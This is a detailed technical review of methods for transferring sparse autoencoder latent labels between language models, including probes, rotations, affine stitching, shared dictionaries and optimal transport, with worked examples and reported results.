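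Tokens can't be aligned across languages, because a translation is a different text. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Linguistic Universals*, propose comparing whole sentences instead. They would train SAEs on Goldfish, a collection of small monolingual language models covering 350 languages, run each SAE on the same sentences in its model's language, and correlate the latents' activations across sentences. They would then pair the latents with the Hungarian algorithm and count a latent as universal if it had counterparts in at least 50%, 75% or 90% of the languages.

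The paper sets out a design and reports no results. Zhou and Salhan expect to find shared latents for punctuation, numbers and similar general patterns, but fixed phrases are a harder case.

One of the proposed baselines, shuffling the order of the latents before matching, changes nothing because the algorithm would find the same pairs again. Another baseline, shuffling the sentences in one language, tests for chance because it breaks the link between each sentence and its translation.

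Finding a Spanish counterpart to the "Once upon a time" latent would require translated fairy tales, because a general set of parallel sentences contains few story openings. Suppose 10,000 sentence pairs include 200 that begin "Once upon a time" in English, with half translated as "Érase una vez" and half as "Había una vez". A Spanish latent that responds only to "Érase una vez" would have a correlation of about 0.70 with the English one, even if both were perfectly reliable, while one that responds to both openings could reach 1.

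The sample would also need stories that open differently and old phrases in the middle of a text. Otherwise, a latent for the first sentence of any document could match just as well.

### When no partner appears

If the best correlation is no higher than chance, the simplest checks are to shift the tokens, search neighbouring layers and add up the activations of several partial matches. With a TopK SAE, it also helps to look at the encoder's output before the SAE discards all but the k largest values. Ognev and colleagues did this for 66 latents in their shared dictionary that seemed exclusive to one model. Without the TopK step, 41 turned out to be shared, one responded weakly in another model, and 24 still appeared exclusive.

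If these checks fail, the next step is to train a linear probe on the second model's activations instead of using its SAE, since a probe can find a direction that the SAE missed. Wang and colleagues point out that SAEs may capture only some of a model's features, and that rare features may behave differently across models.

For "Once upon a time", the probe needs several hundred occurrences of the phrase and at least as many near misses that also end in "time", such as "once in a long time" and "all upon a summer time". (If every near miss ended in another word, the probe could succeed just by recognising "time".) From the model's activation vector x on "time", the probe computes

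probability of the phrase = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Training sets the weights w and the offset b. The test should use new texts, including near misses with wordings that didn't appear in training, and it should cover several layers.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model has a feature for the phrase. At "time", a transformer's attention heads have already copied in information about earlier words, so the probe may combine separate traces of "Once" and "upon" that the model never combines. A useful control is to train the same kind of probe on an arbitrary sequence of similar length, such as "Once beside a time", inserted into ordinary text. If that probe does just as well, the original result is little evidence of a feature for the familiar phrase. Another control is to run the probe on a copy of the model with random weights.

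Failure can be more informative. Suppose the earlier search left a 74% chance that the second model has the feature. If it does, assume the probe succeeds 98% of the time. If it doesn't, assume the probe still succeeds half the time by combining traces of separate words. The probabilities are then:

- after a success: (0.74 × 0.98) / (0.74 × 0.98 + 0.26 × 0.5) ≈ 0.85
- after a failure: (0.74 × 0.02) / (0.74 × 0.02 + 0.26 × 0.5) ≈ 0.10

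A success raises the probability by 11 percentage points and a failure lowers it by 64. With good controls, a success would raise it by more, because the probe would succeed less often in models without the feature.

A successful probe also helps explain why the search failed. Its direction w lies in the same space as the second SAE's decoder directions, so they can be compared by cosine similarity. If one latent's decoder direction is close to w, the matching step probably missed that latent because of an offset or too little text. If w is close to a sum of several latents' directions, that again suggests feature splitting. Otherwise, the probe is the only thing the label can apply to in that model. Only an intervention on the activations can show whether the model uses the probe's direction.

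## Matching through a learned map or a shared dictionary

Matching by activity has to be done separately for each latent, and a narrow latent needs a lot of text before its correlation is reliable. Researchers can instead learn a general map from one model's activations to another's and use it to translate a whole dictionary. They can also train a single dictionary for several models, so that each latent has the same index, and ideally the same label, in all of them.

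### Why raw directions don't compare

Suppose two models each have only two numbers per activation. Model A represents "Once upon a time" as (1, 0) and mathematics as (0, 1). Model B represents the phrase as (0, 1) and mathematics as (−1, 0), the same arrangement rotated by 90 degrees. The two phrase directions have a cosine similarity of 0, while A's mathematics direction has a cosine similarity of 1 with B's phrase direction, so matching by cosine would pair the wrong features. Training does little to make the orientations match, because the later weights can be adjusted to compensate for a rotation of the activations, leaving every prediction unchanged.

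McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, measured the effect in nine versions of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds. An SAE trained on one version failed on the others. Its average explained variance on them was negative from the output of layer 2 onwards, so always guessing the mean activation would have been more accurate.

The repair takes one matrix multiplication. Let A₀ and A₁ hold the two models' activations on the same tokens, with one row per token and the means subtracted. The orthogonal Procrustes method finds the rotation R that makes A₁R as close as possible to A₀:

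A₁ᵀA₀ = USVᵀ (a singular value decomposition)

R = UVᵀ

After this rotation, the same SAE explained 85–99% of the variance in the other models' activations. The rotations looked random, with an average distance from "no rotation" of 31.99, compared with 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions.

### What the rotation does and doesn't restore

McCann's summary on the forum LessWrong, *Features of SAEs are universal*, concludes that SAE features are universal once the rotation is undone. Good reconstruction is weak evidence for this, because an SAE can also reconstruct random noise that shares only the means and covariances of real activations. In a toy model from the same study, the SAE explained 94–98% of the variance in such noise, compared with 98–99% for rotated activations from sibling models.

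Comparing the activations of individual latents is a better test than measuring reconstruction. McCann ran one Pythia SAE on two models and correlated each latent's activations in the first with its activations in the second. Before rotation, the average correlation was at most 0.08. After rotation, it was between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, and between 15% and 51% of latents had a correlation above 0.5. Many labels would therefore be wrong in the second model, even though the reconstruction had recovered.

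Another result is hard to reconcile with the rotation account. When McCann trained a separate SAE on each model, the closest decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.91–0.93 without any rotation. If a random rotation separates the models, a feature's direction in one model should be unrelated to its direction in another, and the best of 4,096 random directions would reach a cosine of only about 0.16. A likely explanation is that all the SAEs started from the same random weights and their decoder directions moved little during training, which may also be a problem in the pruning study. Retraining one SAE from a new seed would test this. Either way, a high cosine between directions from separately trained models shouldn't count as a match.

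The rotation also depends very little on narrow features. McCann used 65,536 tokens for the Pythia SAEs. In a sample that size, a latent with a density of 0.013%, like GPT-2's no. 2150, would be active on about nine tokens, so common features would determine almost all of the fit. A rotation needs both models to have activation vectors of the same length, so it can't map between GPT-2 small (768 dimensions) and Llama 3.1 8B (4,096 dimensions).

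### Affine stitching

An affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds an offset, can connect models of different widths. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained two such maps for each pair of models. If x is the smaller model's activation on a token and y is the larger model's, the maps are

up(x) = Ux + u

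down(y) = Vy + v

and training minimises

‖up(x) − y‖² + ‖down(y) − x‖² + ‖down(up(x)) − x‖² + ‖up(down(y)) − y‖²

The last two terms push the maps to undo each other. This matters because activations have to go from the larger model's space to the smaller model's, through the SAE and back.

These steps collapse into a new SAE for the larger model. In the notation of the first section (encoder matrix E, decoder directions dᵢ, offsets b and c), replacing x with Vy + v and mapping the result up gives

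E′ = EV

b′ = Ev + b

dᵢ′ = Udᵢ

c′ = Uc + u

The latents keep their numbers, so each label carries over with its latent. Checking is also easier because the map gives one candidate in advance. With no search to inflate the correlation, the value expected by chance is near zero.

Chen and colleagues stitched pairs of models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families, with each pair sharing a tokenizer and training text. The transferred SAEs worked, but poorly. The share of variance left unexplained rose from 11% in GPT-2 small to 39% in GPT-2 medium, and from 21% in Gemma 2 2B to 42% in the 9B model. One reason is that the transferred directions can't span more dimensions than the smaller model has, so the SAE for GPT-2 medium can use at most 768 of that model's 1,024 dimensions.

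A transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point. With further training, a transferred SAE for Pythia-160M reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than one trained from scratch. This saving accounts for the computation used for the maps, which was only about 1% of that for a full SAE run, but it assumes that the smaller model's SAE already exists. The latents also moved less during this training than randomly initialised ones, so many of the old labels may still fit, though any latent may have changed.

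### What a linear map does to narrow features

Chen and colleagues also asked which kinds of latent transfer best. They had a language model write five new versions of each sentence in a set, keeping the structure but changing the content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A latent active on all the versions counted as structural, and every other latent as semantic. They then correlated each latent's attributions (its activation times its score for the actual next token) before and after the transfer.

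Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or hardly at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that a larger model uses its extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific meanings, while its basic language features stay similar to those of a smaller model.

A story-opening latent can look structural if the rewritten sentences keep "Once upon a time" and change only the characters, or semantic if they replace the phrase with "Long ago". The narrower the latent, the more it depends on content, so the semantic pattern is probably the better guide. If so, the average quality of a transfer is weak evidence about any one label, and each label has to be checked.

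Linear maps have a more basic problem with narrow features. Where a map sends 768 independent directions, together with its offset, determines where it sends every other direction. A model in superposition has far more than 768 features, so the map can't fit each one independently. Suppose that in two dimensions the common features (1, 0) and (0, 1) in model A correspond to (0, 1) and (1, 0) in model B. To match them, the map must swap the two coordinates, which sends a rare feature at (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6). If model B's direction for that feature is actually (0.8, −0.6), the cosine between the two is only 0.28. Training is unlikely to change the map to fit the rare feature better, because that would add error on the common ones.

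Chen and colleagues' steering experiments fit this explanation. Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its output. The researchers took directions that make Gemma 2 2B answer in another language and mapped them to the 9B model. For comparison, they also computed directions from the 9B model's own activations.

| Language | Answers in that language with the 9B model's own direction | With the direction from the 2B model |
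|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Danish | 65% | 14% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Estonian | 36% | 0% |

Transfer worked better for languages that were more common in ordinary web text. Greek is the strongest evidence, because the 9B model clearly has an effective direction for it that the map failed to recover. The model's own directions weren't always a good baseline, though. For French, its own direction produced only 9%, while the transferred one produced 69%. A language is also a much broader feature than a phrase, so the pattern may not carry over to phrases. But if transfer depends on frequency, a stock phrase is at a disadvantage.

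### From crosscoders to shared dictionaries

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024. A crosscoder is an SAE that reads the activations of several models (or layers) together and produces one list of latents. Each latent has a separate decoder direction for every model:

z = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + b)

x̂₁ = c₁ + z₁d₁,₁ + z₂d₂,₁ + …

x̂₂ = c₂ + z₁d₁,₂ + z₂d₂,₂ + …

Researchers mainly use crosscoders to find differences between models, since a latent specific to one model has a large decoder vector there and a small one in the other. Crosscoders are less suitable for reusing labels because z depends on both models, so checking whether latent 500 is active in the second model also requires running the first.

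Universal SAEs, which Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues developed for vision models in 2025, give every model its own encoder and decoder. At each training step, one randomly chosen model's encoder encodes the input, and every decoder is trained to reconstruct its own model's activations from that code. SPARC, a 2026 method from Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, adds up all the models' codes and keeps the latents with the largest totals, so that the models use the same latents on each input.

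Ognev and colleagues trained both kinds, along with a crosscoder and their own SharedSAE, on the four models they had used to test matching (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). The table shows how each dictionary performed when only one model selected the latents. The last column is the median correlation between a latent's activations in different models. For the separate SAEs, it uses each latent's best match.

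| Dictionary | Explained variance, average | Explained variance, Gemma 3 | Correlation between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.831 | 0.868 | 0.43 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.233 | not given |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.787 | 0.00 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.251 | 0.00 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.821 | 0.79 |

Universal SAEs and SPARC do share some latents across models, despite the zeros. In SPARC, when each model selected latents on its own, Gemma used about 7,700 and OLMo used about 31,000. Correlations were around 0.75 on the heavily used latents that Gemma shared with the other models, but the rarely used ones pulled the median down to zero. Universal SAEs also agreed mainly on frequent latents. Both methods therefore fail on the rarely used latents, which are the ones that matter for narrow labels.

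### One adapter for each model

Kim, Mun and Han (August 2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, keep the shared space dense and add an SAE afterwards. Each model has one linear adapter that maps its standardised activations into a shared space of 3,072 dimensions and another that maps them back. Between the two adapters are small networks that all the models share. Training rewards rebuilding a model's own activations, rebuilding the other models' activations on the same text, and placing the same text close together in the shared space.

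After training on four models, they froze everything and added a fifth, OLMo 2 7B, by fitting only its adapters. They also trained one SAE with 32,768 latents on the common space, using only the original four models. On the same text, any two models shared about 24 of their 32 active latents, which is an overlap of about 0.60 (the number active in both divided by the number active in either). The overlap was just as high for OLMo, even though the SAE was not trained on it. Two of the latents responded to cardinal numbers and nationalities in every model shown.

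However, Kim and colleagues first tested whether a linear map could match each candidate model's activations to those of Llama 3.2 3B. Models scored either above 90% or below 5%, and the project used only those above 90%. The result therefore applies to models already known to be compatible.

OLMo's retrieval score, which measures how reliably its activations can be used to find the same text in another model, was nearly perfect after only 10,000 positions of calibration text. A latent with a density of 0.013% would be active on about one of those positions. As with a rotation, a narrow feature can be mapped correctly only if the relations among more common features happen to determine its position.

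### How SharedSAE works

SharedSAE, from September 2026, trains the models' encoders and decoders around one dictionary of 32,768 latents. Each training step works as follows:

1. Every model reads the same text with its own tokenizer, and the alignment method from the previous section picks out the matching positions.
2. Each model's encoder turns its activation into a list of 32,768 non-negative numbers, one per latent.
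3. Each list is scaled to length 1, and the scaled lists are added together.
4. The 128 latents with the largest totals become the active set for every model.
5. Each model keeps its own original activations for those latents, and its decoder uses them to rebuild its own vector.
6. Each model's list, rescaled to suit the other model, also goes through the other models' decoders, which have to rebuild their own vectors from it.

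The loss is the average error from step 5 plus the average error from step 6, with a small extra term to revive latents that are never active.

Step 3 matters because models work at very different scales. Suppose only one latent can be active, and two models have the lists (3, 4, 0) and (500, 0, 1200). Adding them directly gives (503, 4, 1200), so the third latent is chosen, even though its value in the first model is 0. Scaled to length 1, the lists are (0.60, 0.80, 0) and (0.38, 0, 0.92), and their sum is (0.98, 0.80, 0.92). The first latent is now chosen, and it has a nonzero value in both models. Without the scaling, Gemma had 93% of the influence over which latents were chosen.

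In half of the training steps, a single randomly chosen model selects the latents. This prepares the encoders for normal use, when only one model is running.

To attach a new model, Ognev and colleagues train only that model's encoder, decoder and offsets, and freeze everything else. They select the latents using the original models half of the time and the new model the other half. In tests that initially left out one of the four models, attaching it later took 45 to 49 minutes on one GPU.

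### How well it fits

SharedSAE explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did. Replacing a model's activations with SharedSAE's reconstruction harmed the model's predictions barely more than using a separate SAE's reconstruction. The median correlation between models was 0.79, compared with 0.43 from matching separate SAEs.

That comparison may slightly overstate SharedSAE's advantage. Every dictionary was trained on only 3.9 million positions of text, and Ghosh and colleagues found that the latents of separately trained SAEs are far from stable with so little text. More text might raise the figure for matching, but it probably wouldn't close the gap, since two SAEs for the same Qwen3 model reached only 0.77.

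Models attached after the original training did almost as well as those included in it. One explained about 98% as much variance as its own SAE. An instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 and Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B matched or slightly exceeded their own SAEs. Qwen3.5-2B, which replaces most of its ordinary attention with a different mechanism, reached 97%, but only 43% without training to select latents on its own.

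Ognev and colleagues also tried a simpler way to attach Gemma, fitting a linear map from its activations to Qwen3's and then using Qwen3's encoder. With this method, the variance explained fell from 98% to 69% of what Gemma's own SAE explained, but the latents' correlation with the other models fell only from 0.79 to 0.72. The small drop in correlation matters for reusing labels because labels depend on when a latent is active, and the linear map preserved most of that.

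### Whether the labels carry over

Ognev and colleagues tested labels on 100 latents using the four FADE scores. A language model wrote one label for each shared latent, and they kept the label if its clarity was at least 0.9 in one or more of the models. They then scored it in all four:

| | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In models where the label was clear | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
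| In all four models | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

The clarity of 0.85 is encouraging, but only 17% of the labels passed the filter, so it rests on about 17 latents. It also includes the models in which the label had already passed. Since 10.6% of all the combinations of label and model were clear, a label that was clear somewhere was clear in about 2.5 of the four models on average. For the average to come out at 0.85, clarity in the remaining models must have been about 0.64. (That still means texts written from the label beat random texts about 82% of the time.)

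Separate SAEs also had few clear labels, only 4–10%, so the small number isn't a weakness specific to the shared dictionary. Many of the automatic labels were poor. Several latents got the label "word-initial uppercase fragment". When the labelling model was given each language model's examples separately, it described one latent as "marijuana or drug" terms for Gemma and Llama but "food or drug-related terms" for OLMo. A difference like that may come from the labelling rather than the latent.

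In another test, Ognev and colleagues separately labelled each of four models' versions of 90 latents before comparing the labels. For 88 of the latents, all four labels named the same concept. This is a much better result, but they had chosen most of the 90 from latents that many models used and whose activations already correlated well. It shows that latents with closely matching activations usually deserve the same label, although the 98% agreement rate can't be assumed to hold for the whole dictionary.

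### Shared labels, different effects

Faithfulness, which measures how well a label describes a latent's effect on the output, was low everywhere and only weakly correlated between models (0.37). The correlation for latents' clarity scores was 0.93.

Ognev and colleagues also added each latent's direction to the activations and recorded the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between a latent's lists in different models was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched latents. This understates the agreement, because only identical text counts as a match. A latent for geological layers, for example, promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and Chinese words with the same meaning in Qwen3. Some latents, however, promoted incoherent fragments in every model.

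They then steered text with 12 labelled latents. At a strength equal to the latent's typical strong activation, the labelled concept appeared in an extra 16–22% of continuations, and the text stayed about as coherent as before. Doubling the strength raised this to 30–42% but made the writing visibly worse. Adding random latents of the same size had almost no effect, so the increase depended on the direction added, not just on disturbing the model.

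Latents for broad topics and styles, such as geology and text in capitals, steered all four models. Latents that detect particular tokens, such as month names, large quantities and the years in citations, never steered any of them at any strength. A latent for "Once upon a time" may well belong to this second group, in which case its label could correctly describe the input in every model but be useless for making a model tell fairy tales.

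This test would also miss a small effect, because the experiment added the direction at every position and looked for the concept in 60 tokens of text. If a story-opening latent only makes " upon" more likely after "Once", a better test is to compare the probability of that one token with and without the latent.

### The rare latents

An appendix to the SharedSAE paper gives examples of rare latents that all four models share. These are the six it shows:

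| Latent | Active tokens per 100,000 | Strongest tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8319 | 50 | "free" |
| 29780 | 52 | "i" |
| 11723 | 75 | a comma with a quotation mark |
| 16628 | 22 | "United" |
| 30588 | 20 | "United" |
| 10904 | 56 | "bar" |

Ognev and colleagues use latent 8319 to explain the benefit of a shared dictionary. Someone can read the latent's examples in one model, label it "free", and reuse that label in the other three. The reasoning is sound for this latent because its 15 strongest activations fall on the same 15 places in the text in every model.

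However, the appendix table includes only latents with that agreement, so it shows that perfectly shared rare latents exist, but not how common they are. "Rare" also meant active on 20 to 99 tokens per 100,000. Latent 2150 is active on about 13 and the rarest of the story-opening latents on about 6, so none of them would have qualified. Every example in the table is a single word or punctuation mark.

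The labels are also less informative than they look, because the table gives tokens without their contexts. Two latents have "United" as their strongest token, but one might respond to "United States" and the other to "United Kingdom" or a football club. Similarly, a story-opening latent that is most active on "time" would be listed only as "time".

Other figures in the paper give a better idea of how often rare latents match. Of the 27,439 latents active enough to measure, 86% had a correlation above 0.5 when each model selected alone. Roughly half of the measured latents were active on fewer than 0.1% of tokens. Even if every latent below 0.5 came from this rarer half, about 70% of that half would still be above 0.5.

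However, the failures were concentrated among the rarest latents. About 900 latents had correlations near zero, and their median density was 0.025%, compared with 0.45% for latents with correlations above 0.5. Latent 2150 is about half as dense as the median failure, so it may also fail to match. But correlations based on so few active tokens are noisy, and most latents in that density range may still match.

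The dictionary may not have a story-opening latent, because its training text, FineWeb-Edu, is a collection of educational web pages and probably contains few fairy tales. Even at the rates estimated earlier for ordinary text, "Once upon a time" would occur only about 60 to 130 times in 3.9 million positions.

### How much of the sharing does training force?

The correlation of 0.90 is weak evidence of agreement because all the models select latents together in that setting, which forces the latents to be active on the same tokens. The correlation of 0.79 is a fairer measure because each model selects alone. But training had already rewarded the encoders for agreeing, so the models didn't arrive at this agreement independently.

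Ognev and colleagues measured part of the effect by removing the requirement that each model's list rebuild the other models' activations. They used an earlier version with less training text, so the numbers differ from those above.

| | With cross-reconstruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, relative to separate SAEs | 94.5% | 94.3% |
| Variance explained in another model | 0.60 | 0.04 |
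| Median correlation between models | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Strongest 50 positions that all four models share | 20 | 10 |

Cross-reconstruction therefore accounts for a good part of the agreement. The 0.70 that remains without it still reflects some pressure to agree, because the models' latents were still selected jointly. The 0.43 from matching separate SAEs comes closest to measuring agreement without that pressure, but it is low partly because separate SAEs divide up the same activations differently.

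The first row of the table shows that requiring agreement between the models didn't make reconstruction any worse. Evidently a model's activations can be divided up well in many ways, as retraining from a new seed also suggests. Joint training seems to find a division that suits all the models. If the models had little in common, no such division would exist and reconstruction would be worse.

If latent 8319 is active on "free" in every model, its label is right in every model and can be reused, even if the agreement was forced. But forced agreement is weaker evidence that all the models have a feature for "free". A new model's encoder learns to give high values to latents that were selected using other models. This resembles training a probe for each latent, and a probe can succeed even if the model lacks the feature. If that happened often, we would expect the low faithfulness scores and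 the failure of token detectors to steer, although single models also have latents that detect a token without producing it.

Some of the evidence points to real common structure. The median correlation was still 0.72 on Wikipedia, which the dictionary had not been trained on. Ognev and colleagues also created artificial models that shared 512 known concepts. The shared dictionary recovered at least as many of these as separate SAEs did and, as expected, failed when the models had nothing in common.

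A stricter test would be to attach a language model with random weights to the frozen dictionary. SAEs find readable single-token latents even in such models, so some labels would probably work there too. If the labels "free" and "United" worked as well there as in trained models, the reason would be the shared text, not anything the models had learned. A label for "Once upon a time" that worked in trained models but failed in the random one would be much better evidence of a shared feature.

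## Deciding how far a label can be reused

All of these methods can find a candidate match for a labelled latent, but the two latents may be similar in one way and differ in another. In November 2026, Suvorikova and colleagues set out three ways to compare two latents: by direction, by activity and by effect on the model's output. Which comparison matters depends on what the label will be used for.

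### Direction, activity and effect

Their definitions assume two SAEs trained at the same place in the same model. Direction similarity is the cosine between the decoder directions, d₁ and d₂. Activity similarity compares the activations, z₁ and z₂, over many tokens:

activity similarity = average of z₁z₂ / √(average of z₁² × average of z₂²)

This is the Pearson correlation without the subtraction of the means, which makes almost no difference for rare latents.

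Measuring effect similarity, which the paper calls causal similarity, requires running the rest of the model. For each token, researchers subtract one latent's contribution and record the change in every output score, then do the same for the other latent. They take a single cosine between the two sets of changes across all tokens. The cosine is −1 if removing one latent always has the opposite effect of removing the other.

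Direction similarity and activity similarity can disagree completely, as mentioned in the first section, even when the latents rebuild the activations perfectly. Suppose the activations always lie along one direction, with varying strength. One latent could be active only when the strength is at most 2, and another only when it is above 2. Both add the same direction, so their direction similarity is 1, but they are never active together, so their activity similarity is 0. Suppose instead that the activations always contain two perpendicular directions in equal amounts, with a latent for each. The two latents have identical activations, so their activity similarity is 1, but their direction similarity is 0.

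### Effect as a product

Suvorikova and colleagues proved that, in a simplified case,

effect similarity = activity similarity × output cosine

The output cosine is the cosine between Jd₁ and Jd₂, where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that converts a small change in the activations into a change in the output scores. The formula assumes that J is the same for every token and that each latent's contribution is small enough for J to accurately describe the effect of removing it.

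Under these assumptions, removing the first latent changes the output by −z₁Jd₁, and removing the second changes it by −z₂Jd₂. The dot product of the two changes is z₁z₂ times a number that is the same for every token, so that number can be taken outside the average. Dividing by the sizes of the changes then gives the two factors in the formula.

The earlier pair of latents were active on 400 and 200 tokens and shared 180, which gave an activity similarity of 0.64. If their output cosine is 0.5, their effect similarity is 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32. Effect similarity could not exceed 0.64 for this pair even if the two directions had identical effects.

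The output cosine can be very different from the direction similarity. If u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, the directions u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v have a cosine of 0.98. But if the later layers ignore u, only the v parts reach the output, and the output cosine is −1. The later layers can also convert perpendicular directions into the same change in the output.

Assuming a constant J is reasonable for Llama's latent 10136, which is followed only by a normalisation step and the final matrix, but much less safe for GPT-2's latent 2150, which is followed by eleven layers. If J varies, tokens on which the latents have large effects count for more, and effect similarity can exceed activity similarity. Removing an active latent may also be too large a change for J to describe. For example, if the output is a + 5a³, using J would predict that moving a from 0 to −1 lowers the output by 1, but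 it falls by 6. The formula helps explain why a match can fail, but finding the actual effect requires removing the latent and measuring the change.

### What changes between two models

Activity similarity needs the least adjustment, because it works as before once the tokens are aligned. Comparing directions requires a map between the models or a shared space. Kim and colleagues tested their shared space by replacing each model's activations with reconstructions from the shared SAE. Relative to a baseline that replaced the activations with zeros, the shared SAE preserved 94–99% as much of the models' predictive performance as separately trained SAEs did. This is good evidence for the space as a whole, but a rare direction could be wrong without affecting the average much.

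Comparing effects is harder because the models have different later layers and vocabularies. One solution is to choose continuations that both models can produce, such as " upon" and " there" after "Once", and record how removing each latent changes their log-probabilities. Raw logits are less suitable because adding the same number to all of them alters the cosine but not the predictions. If the log-probabilities change by −2 and 0 in GPT-2 and by −1.2 and −1.6 in Llama, the cosine between the two sets of changes is 0.6. The product formula still holds under the same assumptions, with each direction multiplied by its own model's J.

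### One latent with several partners

A latent in one dictionary may correspond to several in another. Suvorikova and colleagues handle this with optimal transport, which finds the way to move weight from one dictionary's latents to the other's with the lowest total penalty. Each latent's weight is its share of its dictionary's energy, where a latent's energy is its average squared activation. The penalty for moving one unit of weight between two latents is 2 × (1 − activity similarity).

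A transport plan is a table of how much weight moves from each latent in the first dictionary to each latent in the second. Each row must add up to the weight of its latent in the first dictionary, and each column to the weight of its latent in the second. The method finds the plan that minimises the cost plus a small penalty for concentrating the weight in a few entries.

Suppose a small dictionary has a latent that marks sentences opening with "Once", and that it is active at strength 1 on 100 tokens. In a wider dictionary, one latent covers the 64 tokens that follow "Once upon a time", and another covers the remaining 36. The activity similarities with the broad latent are

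64 / √(100 × 64) = 0.8

36 / √(100 × 36) = 0.6

The two narrow latents have similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 with the broad latent, each the square root of that narrow latent's share of the energy. The plan sends 64% of the broad latent's weight to the first and 36% to the second. A matching rule with a threshold of 0.7 would miss the second narrow latent, even though it is never active without the broad one. The average cost is 0.64 × 0.4 + 0.36 × 0.8, or about 0.54, so a positive cost doesn't necessarily mean that information is missing.

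The shares also show that the broad latent's label can be reused for the narrow latents, but not the other way round. "Sentence opening with 'Once'" is true of both narrow latents, while "Once upon a time" fits only 64% of the broad latent's energy. The share of tokens may be different, because energy is squared activation, so a token with an activation of 3 contributes nine times as much as one with an activation of 1.

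Real pairs can be just as lopsided. Suvorikova and colleagues compared two SAEs for TinyStories-1M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, and looked at two latents whose top tokens included "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan sent 98.75% of one latent's weight to the other, but that weight made up only 54.76% of the other's total.

Transport can also represent absorption, where a phrase latent takes over part of a broader latent's role. If the "Once" latent in the second dictionary is inactive at the end of the phrase, the transport plan sends the missing share of its weight to the phrase latent. But the new phrase latent can have a different effect from the original even if both are active on the same tokens. Suppose the original phrase direction lowers a certain output score by 1, and the "Once" direction raises it by 1. A phrase latent that has absorbed twice as much of the "Once" direction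 as it has of its own raises the score instead of lowering it.

These shares are exact only when the related latents are considered by themselves, because other latents in a full dictionary can take some of the same weight. The shares also depend on the text. In TinyStories-1M, they differed significantly between stories about animals and stories about families in 91 of 120 tests.

Low-energy latents are especially hard to match. In SAEs for GPT-2 small and two other models, the latents with the lowest 10% of the energy accounted for 28–40% of the cost of matching different seeds, while those with the highest 50% accounted for 16–29%. In a simulation, the method's confidence intervals were also much too narrow when a few rare documents had a large influence. For narrow latents, transport is therefore better at suggesting groups of candidates than at confirming a match.

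### Comparing the contexts

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, use transport differently. They represent each latent by the contexts in which it is most active, and measure how far apart two latents' contexts are:

1. Find the tokens that most strongly activate each latent.
2. Give each token a weight in proportion to its activation.
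3. Represent every token by the target layer's activation vector at that position, even if the latent comes from another layer.
4. Calculate the lowest cost of moving one latent's weights onto the other's (the Wasserstein distance).
5. Match each latent to its nearest neighbour.

Two latents can match without being active on the same tokens. Suppose one latent's contexts lie at 0 and 1 on a line and another's at 0.1 and 1.1, all with equal weight. The latents share no contexts, but the distance between them is only 0.1. This could help match latents for a rare phrase, because they may respond most strongly to different occurrences of it.

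Cao and colleagues tested the method between layers of one model, with a language model judging whether matched latents had similar labels. These are the shares of 100 sampled pairs that it judged similar:

| Layers matched | Context distance | Cosine of decoder directions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68% | 66% |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 59% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 35% | 8% |

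The gains in Gemma were large, but most matches between distant layers were still wrong. Replacing latents with their matches also gave almost the same prediction loss under both methods, so the better labels aren't evidence that the matched latents had more similar effects. The method could work between models if the second model supplied the activation vectors for the same text, but Cao and colleagues didn't test this.

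They also proved that a nearest neighbour can be trusted if the gap between the best and second-best distances is more than twice the largest measurement error. If each distance could be off by 0.05, a match at 0.30 is safe when the second-best distance is 0.42, but not when it is 0.38. Llama has several latents with story-opening labels, so the gap could be narrow.

### Ruling out false matches

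**Mismatched pairs** show how similar unrelated latents look. Ognev and colleagues randomly re-paired their shared latents with others of similar frequency 100 times. On an average token, all four models selected about 59 of the same 128 latents, compared with about 3 after re-pairing. The comparison matters more for their measure of how evenly the models used a latent, which was 3.88 out of 4 for the shared latents and 3.65 for random pairs.

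Held-out text guards against choosing a partner that happened to do well on one sample. The search should use one set of documents and the final measurement another, with no copies of the same story in both. Counting how many different documents the strongest activations come from is also useful. For one of six latents that Ognev and colleagues examined closely, these activations came from only a few documents.

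**Near-miss phrases** test whether two latents share an exact meaning or only a topic. Ognev and colleagues searched for 13 kinds of concept, using eight pairs of closely matched texts for each. A latent had to respond more to the text with the concept in all four models, and its strongest activations on new text had to fit the concept too. Most candidates failed, often because they responded to a related topic.

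**Models with random weights** show how much of a match comes from the text alone. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, another kept the trained token vectors and randomised the other weights, and a third was the model before training. In a control, each token got a new random vector every time it appeared.

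In many settings, labels for the randomised models scored about as well on fuzzing as labels for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores for the control were close to chance. An SAE can find latents for individual tokens even in a random network, because the network still gives each token a consistent input vector.

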